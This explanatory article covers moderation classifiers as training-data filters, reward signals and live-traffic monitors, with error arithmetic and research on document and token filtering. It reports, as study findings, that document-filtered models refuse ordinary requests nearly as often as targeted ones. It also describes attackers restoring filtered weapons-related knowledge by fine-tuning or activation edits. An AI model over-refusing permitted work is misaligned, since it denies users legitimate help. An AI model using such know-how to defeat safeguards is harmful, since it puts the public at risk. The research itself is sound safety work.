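# Moderation classifiers as training-data filters, reward signals and traffic monitors

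## What is a moderation classifier, and where can it be used in a model's life?

A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how strongly a piece of text or an image appears to break a written content policy. Online platforms use these classifiers to sort users' posts. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use them to check users' messages and the model's replies. Before training a language model, developers can also use the same classifier, or a closely related one, to pick out documents to remove from the training data. During training, they can use it to score the model's answers.

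### What goes in and what comes out

OpenAI offers its moderation classifier free to developers. According to its developer guide, the current version, omni-moderation-latest, accepts text and images but not audio. A program sends it text, an image or both, and gets back one overall yes-or-no flag. For each category of harm, the program also gets a yes or no, a score between 0 and 1, and a note of whether the score applies to the text, the image or both. In the guide's example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

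A classifier's taxonomy is its list of categories, with definitions and rulings on borderline cases. OpenAI's has thirteen categories in six families: harassment and hate (each with a separate category for threats), illicit advice (with one for violence and weapons), self-harm (with one for stated intent and one for instructions), sexual content (with one for minors) and violence (with one for graphic depictions). The definitions settle cases that people might otherwise label differently. Hateful abuse of chess players counts as harassment rather than hate, because chess players are not a protected group. "How to shoplift" counts as illicit, and sex education does not count as sexual content. Seven categories, including hate and sexual content involving minors, cover text only. A picture sent without text scores 0 in all seven because the model does not check it for them.

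*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI built an earlier version of its moderation classifier. The team took a small GPT model already trained on a large body of text and replaced its final layer with eight small networks, one per category, that each output a single number. The outputs are independent, so one text can score high in several categories at once. The team then trained the model on labelled examples, some gathered from live traffic through repeated rounds of scoring and labelling.

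A score reflects the kind of content, but whether that content is harmful depends on its context. "I will kill you" counts as violence in Markov and colleagues' taxonomy, though a reader may see nothing wrong with it in a novel. OpenAI warns in its guide that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content being refused. The company therefore advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

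Acting on a score requires a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. OpenAI chose the thresholds behind the yes-or-no flags in its record. A developer who wants a stricter or looser rule can set their own thresholds on the raw scores, but has to keep checking them, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and the same text may then score differently.

Some classifiers take the policy itself as an input, so an operator can change the taxonomy by editing a document. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends two open models for classifying content against whatever policy the operator provides. Classifiers built on a language model in this way are often called guard models.

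### Measuring the errors

At any threshold, a classifier can miss a real violation or flag something harmless. Recall is the share of real violations that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations. The lower the precision, the more of their time human reviewers spend on false alarms.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all content that really violates the policy. Suppose that 1,000,000 messages arrive and 1,000 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds good. It flags 900 of the harmful messages and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, which makes 9,990 false alarms. A reviewer who opens all 10,890 flagged messages finds a violation in 900 of them, so precision is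 about 8%, and eleven flags in every twelve are wrong. In general, with prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The prevalence of undesired content in real traffic can be higher or lower than in this example. Markov and colleagues found that 3.4% of items in a random sample of OpenAI's production traffic warranted at least one label for undesired content. At that prevalence, the same classifier would reach a precision of 76%. But individual categories can be much rarer. They found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and threatening hate in 0.017%, and at those rates precision would fall to about 3.5% and 1.5%. For half the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.09%. Accuracy is a poor measure of these differences, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be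 right about 99.9% of the messages in the example.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. To compare classifiers without choosing one threshold, researchers compute precision and recall at every threshold, plot one against the other and measure the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1. A classifier that assigns scores at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the fraction of test items that are violations, so 0.6 is poor when half the items are violations and impressive when one in a thousand is.

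OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists text-only AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) scores from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI measured these on public data when it released the model in 2024, and AUPRC depends on the dataset as well as the classifier. Markov and colleagues found that a model trained only on public data scored 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's production traffic. After they added synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production samples to the training data, it scored 0.621. Results also depend on how a dataset defines its categories. Markov and colleagues' classifier beat Perspective API, a rival service for scoring comments, on a test set labelled with OpenAI's taxonomy, but lost to it on most categories of a dataset from Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective.

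A better classifier can raise precision without lowering recall, which changing the old classifier's threshold normally can't do. OpenAI's announcement *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) introduced a new image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 100 images to find 10 abusive ones, the new one would flag 52 to find the same number, nearly doubling precision.

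Average recall can still hide large differences between groups. OpenAI also published the new classifier's recall by group. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) drew attention to this gap in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* and praised the company for disclosing it, since other makers of such classifiers publish nothing comparable.

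### Three stages, three jobs

Pre-training is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus of web pages, reference works, computer code and other writing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images.

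Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it on example answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After testing the model, the developer deploys it, or releases it to users, and can then watch the traffic for misuse.

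A moderation classifier can be used at each stage of a model's life. As a filter, it scores the documents in the pre-training corpus, and the developer drops those that score above a threshold. Even a 1% false positive rate over a billion images removes about ten million harmless ones. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* that filtering alone cannot deal with nuanced harms that depend on context. The company found that most of its effective testing and safeguards came after pre-training.

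The classifier can supply rewards or labels during post-training by scoring the model's own answers. A high harm score can lower an answer's reward or mark the answer for removal from the set of examples. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document about the model's training and safety tests, describes a similar use of scores. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored its responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then used the scores as a reward signal. Sycophancy is not one of the thirteen moderation categories, so this is evidence that such scores can be used as rewards, but not that OpenAI reused a moderation classifier to produce them.

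As a monitor, the classifier scores live conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that checks the voice models' inputs and outputs during the conversation. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken warning or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI also uses its monitoring to measure prevalence and to enforce its policies against abusers. Its account of preparing for Astra lists offline detection alongside classifiers that act in the live system, so not all monitoring has to happen in real time.

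OpenAI's moderation service returns scores for a streamed answer only once the full answer exists, so a developer who wants to block harmful text has to hold the answer back until then. False alarms also affect users who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5.6 system card that its stricter cybersecurity safeguards can create friction for these users, and it let them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

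| | Filter (pre-training) | Reward or label (post-training) | Monitor (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | A document or image | One answer, usually with its prompt | A message, an answer or a whole conversation |
| Volume | The whole corpus: for GPT-6 Astra, over 10 trillion text tokens and over 1 billion images | The answers that the developer samples in training | All live traffic, for as long as the model is in service |
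| Time allowed | Hours or days, since nobody is waiting | Short, since the next training step needs the score | Seconds or less to intervene; longer for later review |
| Prevalence | Varies with the source of the data | Varies with the prompts that the developer chooses | Usually low: 3.4% for any category and 0.017% for threatening hate in Markov and colleagues' samples |
| Cost of a miss | The model learns from harmful material | Training reinforces a harmful answer | Harmful content reaches a user, or misuse continues |
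| Cost of a false alarm | The model loses useful material | The model learns to refuse requests that the policy allows | The system interrupts a harmless user, or a reviewer wastes time |

A developer can also use a classifier to evaluate a model before release, by counting how often the model's answers to a fixed set of test prompts break the policy.

### What developers have disclosed about reuse

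The idea of using one classifier in several places dates back to OpenAI's paper on its moderation model. Markov and colleagues wrote that such classifiers can check the inputs and outputs of language models, filter training datasets at scale, and help evaluate models.

OpenAI later filtered training data in this way for GPT-4o and GPT-5, reusing the classifier it also offers for live moderation. In the GPT-4o card, it reported using its Moderation API, through which developers access the classifier, and other safety classifiers to filter out CSAM, hateful content, violence and material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 likewise says that OpenAI used the Moderation API and safety classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data.

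OpenAI's wording in 2026 is vaguer. In its April card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentioned only "safety classifiers" when describing the training data, and it used the same phrase for the GPT-5.6 preview and for GPT-Live in July. The cards do not make clear whether OpenAI replaced the Moderation API with classifiers built for the corpus or merely shortened the description.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits even that phrase. Its section on training data mentions neither the Moderation API nor safety classifiers, only filtering through "our data processing pipeline". OpenAI gave slightly more detail in the public summary of Astra's training content, dated a day earlier, where it wrote that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, model-based classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. "May include"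 commits the company to little, and content that is illegal under European Union law is a narrower category than the content a moderation taxonomy covers.

Other companies describe similar practices, mostly for child safety. Runway, a video-generation company, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it combines hash-matching, child safety classifiers and moderation by language models to keep sexual content, whether of minors or adults, out of its training data. Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit that sells detection software, markets a single classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training datasets, inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists Thorn's Safer classifier among the tools the company uses to detect and report CSAM.

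## How does a classifier filter a pre-training corpus, and how well does it judge documents?

To filter a pre-training corpus, a developer scores every document, sets a threshold, removes the documents that score above it, replaces the lost text and trains the model on the result. OpenAI has published little about how it does any of this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail about its filter, which was meant to limit what models learn about dual-use biology, knowledge that can help people make either medicines or weapons. Most moderation taxonomies have no category for dual-use biology, but the steps would be the same for hate speech or sexual content.

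### From scores to a training set

The main corpus contained about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens. The last phase of training used another 50 billion tokens, with a larger share of scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues began with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a large language model had extracted from papers on the topic. They kept documents with fewer than two of these terms without further checks, including about 92% of the web documents. The strictest version of the filter deleted all the rest. Other versions passed them to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, and deleted only those that scored above a threshold.

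That classifier can process at most 8,192 tokens, so O'Brien and colleagues cut longer documents into chunks, scored each chunk, and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This catches a harmful passage buried in a long page, but it also makes long harmless pages more likely to be removed by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless page of 20 chunks with a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Errors within one page are probably correlated, so the real figure should be lower, but a false positive rate measured on short texts will still underestimate the rate for long ones.

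The team set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it preferred removing too much to removing too little. This removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2%, so only about 3% of the documents scored between the two thresholds.

Deleting documents leaves less text to train on, which alone might make a filtered model perform worse. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, going through the filtered data slightly more than once to reach that total. In the last phase, they also replaced deleted documents with ones that contained blocked terms but that the classifier had cleared, so that the training data would still include about as much science. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful pages as lessons, podcasts and conversations. For example, a page showing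 a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism.

### Why most documents never reach a large model

Running a small classifier over a whole corpus takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues report that their most computationally intensive filter used 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model. About two-thirds of that was used by a large language model to label documents and write extra training examples for the classifier. Running the classifier took about 0.25% of the training computation, partly because the blocklist had already cleared most of the corpus.

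Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did not use a blocklist in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They scored a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The company Reflection pre-trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), which would take about 12,000 GPU-hours to score at the same rate. That is a small fraction of the compute used in a large training run. Training the largest version of the Swiss open model Apertus took more than 6 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*).

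Filtering with a large language model would take far more compute. Minder and colleagues estimated the compute needed for a related job, having a model write a short comment on each of 102 million documents, about a tenth of a trillion-token corpus. The estimates ranged from 10,800 to 1.7 million GPU-hours, depending on the model. Scoring a document would take less compute than commenting on it because the output is shorter, but a filter has to score every document in the corpus, not just a tenth of them.

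Prompting a small language model to score documents saves compute, but the scores can be badly wrong. Maini and colleagues prompted several models to rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. An even smaller Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, citing illegal activity. Developers' practical options are therefore to fine-tune a small classifier for the job or to use a very lightweight method to select documents for a more compute-intensive check.

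In a two-stage filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built, the second stage can only restore documents that the first stage flagged, so whatever the first stage misses goes into the training set. Their first stage, a blocklist, had a recall of 98% on labelled test documents, but most of these were scientific papers or rewrites of them. A forum post containing the same knowledge might use fewer technical terms, which would make it easier for the blocklist to miss. To prepare the second stage, a classifier, for other kinds of text, the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added labelled web documents to the classifier's training data. When the team also added web documents to the test set, the blocklist's precision fell from 58% to 44%.

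### What Anthropic found when it filtered and retrained

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several ways of scoring documents and then trained models on the filtered data. Their target was information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried five kinds of scorer:

- a list of dangerous names and terms, with a score based on how densely they occur in a document
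- FastText, a very cheap classifier that learns from words and pairs of words
- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a "constitution", a written statement of what counts as harmful
- a comparison between an ordinary language model and one specialised in harmful text, which flags a document if the specialised model predicts its words much better

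The team had no labelled documents for testing the scorers, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models. A version of the same model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The team then compared the scorers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. It left out the list of terms, which it had designed to catch only some of the harmful material.

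The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model. The team also read a sample of the flagged real documents and found that they matched what it wanted to remove. This is some evidence of good precision, but it doesn't show how much the filter missed.

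The team then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. To give both the same number of examples, it built the filtered set from a larger initial pool. It tried several thresholds and highlighted the results at 0.939. At that setting, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets 25%. What matters is how much of the margin over chance was left:

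(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The margin shrank by 33%, as Anthropic reported, though the stated error ranges allow anything from 25% to 41%. If a model guesses at random whenever it hasn't learned an answer, the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. The filter did reduce what the model learned, but even the unfiltered model had learned little, and the effect on a larger model could be quite different.

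Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose at this threshold, though the mathematics results were noisy, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others.

The team also tried combining scorers. Adding the list of dangerous terms to the fine-tuned classifier brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents. Adding the prompted Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse, even though Sonnet had done best on the test. The model trained with this two-step filter scored slightly higher on WMDP than the model trained with no filtering.

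Chen and colleagues suggested that distribution shift could be the cause, since the test documents were a language model's direct answers to exam questions, while the corpus contained real documents of many kinds. They also thought that a prompt might be too crude a way to define harm, and that a classifier could learn finer distinctions from labelled examples. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the second step could only clear documents that the first had flagged, as in the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, then Sonnet must have cleared documents that taught the model something about weapons. Whatever the cause, a difference of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic text poorly predicted which filter would work.

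### An audit of the SafeLM classifier

Minder and colleagues checked more directly how well a classifier judges web documents. They used the classifier that Maini and colleagues released with SafeLM, a family of safety-focused models. It scores documents from 0 to 5, and Minder and colleagues treated documents scoring 3 or more as harmful. In their pool, 4.7% of distinct documents met that threshold, including 1.0% that scored 5, or "severe".

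A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then rescored samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, Opus agreed on only 2.7%, or about 26, and rated 61% benign (a score of 0 or 1). Typical false alarms were WHOIS records (which list the owners of internet domains), pages full of piracy keywords, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets, and source code.

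Precision was low at the other flagged scores too. Opus gave a lower score to 98% of the documents that the classifier had scored 4 and to 85% of those it had scored 3. Documents scored 3 are the largest group, and a lower score puts them below the threshold. The 3s that Opus lowered and the benign documents among those the classifier rated severe make up about 60% of everything it flagged, so by Opus's standard, a filter that deleted documents scoring 3 or more would be wrong at least that often.

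The classifier had looked much better on its own test set, where 19 of the 28 documents it scored 5 belonged there, a precision of 68%, according to figures from Maini and colleagues. Some of the gap between 68% and 2.7% comes from the change of corpus. The classifier was trained mainly on FineWeb, a cleaned-up collection of web pages, and Minder and colleagues applied it to a different mix. The judge also changed from GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the original test set, to Opus, and GPT-4o-mini may apply the scale more strictly. We can learn little about the classifier from a disagreement over 4 or 5, but a difference in strictness is unlikely to explain why so many "severe" documents got a 0 or 1.

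Maini and colleagues had also trained the classifier to err on the side of flagging, by weighting mistakes on unsafe examples 100 times as heavily as mistakes on safe ones. For their own filter, they combined a smaller version of the classifier with a prompted language model and took the higher of the two scores. On the test set, this raised recall for documents at 3 or above from 56% with the released classifier alone to 87%, but lowered precision from 75% to 37%.

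In their main experiments, Minder and colleagues added short moral reflections to flagged documents instead of deleting them, so false alarms did less damage. The model can still learn from a harmless page that has an unnecessary reflection.

The audit can't measure how many harmful documents the classifier missed, because both samples came from documents that had already scored 3 or more. Within that group, the classifier seldom rated a document too low. Opus moved only 3 of 1,000 documents scored 3 or 4 up to severe. But nobody checked the other 95% of the corpus, where even a tiny rate of misses would matter. Scaled up, the audit suggests that correctly flagged severe documents make up about 0.04% of the corpus. The classifier has therefore found about 80% of the severe documents if one in 10,000 unflagged documents is also severe, but only about 29% if the rate is one in 1,000. Finding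 out which rate is closer would require labelling at least several thousand randomly chosen documents that the classifier had passed.

A classifier that raises many false alarms can also miss many documents it should flag, and the original test set gives some idea of how many. The released classifier found 84 of the 151 documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or higher. Nine of the 38 documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 5 received a 0 from the classifier.

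### Why a web page is harder to judge than a message

Part of the problem is that moderation classifiers often apply a policy written for another purpose. Perspective API scores comments, and it counts one as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that other people would probably quit the conversation. A calmly written page of racist propaganda may not fit that definition. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) compared Perspective with a filter aimed at hate speech, propaganda and misinformation, and found that Perspective missed most of what the other filter removed. For the web corpus described in *WanJuan-CC* (2024), developers still trained a toxicity filter on a public set of online comments with labels such as "insult", "threat" and "obscene".

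Guard models built for conversations have a similar problem. Meta built Llama Guard 3 to check users' prompts and a model's responses, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). When Maini and colleagues tried it on web pages, its judgments agreed poorly with GPT-4o-mini's scores. The comparison was somewhat unfair because their scale counts mild profanity and unqualified financial advice as slightly unsafe, while Llama Guard 3 follows a different policy. But a developer who reuses a guard model as a filter also adopts its policy.

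Length is a more obvious difference, but it may not be the main reason that classifiers miss toxic web pages. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) argued that existing tools fail on web pages because they were designed for single sentences. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 pages, then ran Perspective on each page in chunks of 500 characters. It found 51% of the toxic pages. But it did almost as badly on the much shorter texts in OpenAI's public test set, where it found 55% of the toxic ones, so it probably has some other problem. Mendu and colleagues point out that Perspective was trained mainly on hate, sexual content and bias, while their categories also include self-harm, illegal activity and misinformation.

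Quotation and reporting are harder to deal with, because many web pages discuss harm without promoting it, such as news stories about attacks, histories of racism and medical advice on preventing suicide. Mendu and colleagues distinguish these "topical" pages from "toxic" ones, and estimated that 3.9% of the pages in FineWeb were toxic and 10.6% topical. A classifier that flagged every page in both groups, and nothing else, would have perfect recall but a precision of only about 27%. On Common Crawl, the raw web archive from which FineWeb comes, its precision would be about 55%. Careful curation makes the problem worse here because it keeps more news, health and legal pages and removes pages such as shopping sites.

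Even a classifier trained to make this distinction has trouble with it. HarmFormer, which Mendu and colleagues built for web pages, found 88% of toxic sexual pages but only 44% of toxic pages involving hate and violence. Most of its false alarms were pages that merely reported an incident. A guard model checking a chat can use the user's request to judge the purpose of a hateful sentence. On a web page, the surrounding text may be the only evidence of that purpose, and splitting the page into chunks can remove it.

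Vocabulary from medicine and other specialist fields can mislead a filter. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) filtered adult pages by web address alone, partly because word lists applied to the text had removed too much legal and medical material from earlier corpora. Specialist language can also hide harmful content. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested guard models on prompts and responses from specialist fields. At thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, Llama Guard 3 caught only 35.5% of the harmful prompts and 48.1% of the harmful responses. This weakness could carry over to documents in the same fields, but the test doesn't show how large it would be there because it didn't include web pages.

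Source code and records full of personal details also cause false alarms in conversations. *Clio* (2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in how people use its models, reported that safety classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networking. These requests resemble WHOIS records and source code, two of the typical false alarms in the SafeLM audit. The SafeLM classifier's training data may have contributed to its false alarms. Maini and colleagues combined 30,000 examples from FineWeb, most of them safe, with 9,000 toxic ones from a set of online comments, a collection of machine-written hate speech and the forum 4chan. A domain record resembles neither ordinary web prose nor a hateful post, so the classifier had few similar examples to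 learn from.

Classifiers judge documents much better after training on the same kind of document. Mendu and colleagues tested HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, on web pages and got an F1 of 0.39. Fine-tuning it on labelled web pages raised the F1 to 0.81 with the same 512-token limit. Doubling the limit to 1,024 tokens in a different model added only 0.02. GPT-4o had labelled both the training and test pages using the same prompt, so some of HateBERT's gain was just better agreement with GPT-4o's labels. With that prompt, GPT-4o missed 21% of the pages that experts labelled toxic.

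## What does filtering change in the model that is trained?

Developers filter training data mainly to stop a model from learning particular knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, or from picking up a manner of speaking, such as the abuse common on some web forums. Filtering has worked much better against knowledge, but many moderation categories, including hate and harassment, are mostly about manner. Filtering out toxic language makes a model's output less toxic, but it also makes the model worse at recognising toxicity and sometimes harder to correct later.

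### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the weapons-knowledge test that Anthropic also used.

A model can sometimes pick the right option in a multiple-choice test from the wording alone, so O'Brien and colleagues built a set of questions that resist such shortcuts. They also used a second format, which hides the list of options from the model and compares the probabilities it assigns to each answer. In this format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes a chosen subject. The team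 found no apparent loss in the filtered models' general knowledge outside biology or in their everyday reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 filter removed only about a third of its model's margin over guessing, though on a different model and a broader set of questions.

Filtering worked best against attempts to restore the removed knowledge through further training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and post-training safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards had. They did badly against only one kind of attack, which altered their internal activations directly. This attack raised scores on the multiple-choice questions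 but not in the other format, so the team suspects that it improved the models' test-taking rather than their knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that an attacker with the equipment to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

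Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract but hard for a non-expert without it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no defence the team tried withstood a supplied abstract combined with fine-tuning on the topic. A model with web search can find such abstracts itself. A company that hosts the model can check the search results, but it can't do this for a copy that someone else has downloaded.

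### Filtering single tokens

A document filter keeps or deletes a whole document, even if only one paragraph is harmful. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving neighbouring subjects such as biology. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show real dangerous capabilities.

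To get examples of medical and non-medical tokens, Rathi and Radford first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, of which 600 remained after a quality check. Rathi and Radford labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any of them was active. This let them label the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over the corpus. It reached an F1 of 0.89 on web pages.

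Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never processes them.

To measure the effect, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. At their largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 30 times less compute than the model trained after document filtering, and over 7,000 times less than the one trained after token removal. Both figures grew with model size. The 7,000 figure is rough, because an unfiltered model trained with so little compute would be smaller than any they describe training, so the figure seems to depend on extending a trend line.

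Token filtering also did better on the other tests. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. One answer called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

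Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it took to undo the filtering. They compared their filtered models with one from which they had tried to remove medical knowledge after training (unlearning). To catch up with an unfiltered model, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned one, the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The advantage of document filtering was much larger in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the two teams compared it with different safeguards and measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues had also deliberately filtered too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced precision against recall.

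The method used to filter out a subject affects how well a model can later learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. After token removal, a model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. The same models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one and answer the other.

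When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold to catch more medical text made up for a weak classifier, but it also made the models worse at everything else. Larger models lost less because they could learn enough from the text that remained.

### Filtering out toxic language

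Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran some of the first large experiments on toxicity filters. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two public corpora. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with Perspective API and deleted those above a threshold, which they set at five different levels. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the loosest threshold (0.95) removed 2% of the data and the strictest (0.3) removed 39%.

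Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity, even after every model had been fine-tuned on labelled examples. The models that recognised it best were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. Developers often build moderation classifiers by fine-tuning a language model, and one trained on filtered data may be a poor starting point.

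Strict filtering also hurt performance on questions unrelated to toxicity. Average scores on a large set of question-answering tests fell by 2.7% at the strictest threshold and rose by 0.2% at the loosest. Part of the loss may come from having less data, because Longpre and colleagues did not replace the deleted text. But the text the toxicity filter removed was probably useful in itself, since a filter for low-quality text removed more of C4 (54%) and average scores still rose slightly. Books, for example, scored high for both quality and profanity. When the team left books out of the other corpus, the Pile, the model produced less toxic output, but it also became worse at recognising toxicity and scored lower on question answering.

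Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the models' outputs. If Perspective misses some kind of abuse, that abuse stays in the training data and isn't counted in the toxicity score when the model repeats it. The measured drop in toxicity may therefore overstate the real one.

### Why some toxic data may help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge a corpus by how the model behaves after post-training. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, adding posts from the forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

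Their argument rests on how a model represents concepts internally. Researchers can often describe a concept as a direction in the space of a model's activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular and some must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

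Here vᵢ is a unit vector. Entanglement is 0 if vᵢ is perpendicular to all the other directions and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the most entangled concept has an entanglement of at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). In Li and colleagues' toy model, 12 concepts shared 4 dimensions, so the highest entanglement had to be at least 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and their entanglement fell as the team added more examples of them. If toxicity is similarly rare in a clean corpus, pushing a model away from it will also disturb unrelated concepts whose directions overlap with toxicity's.

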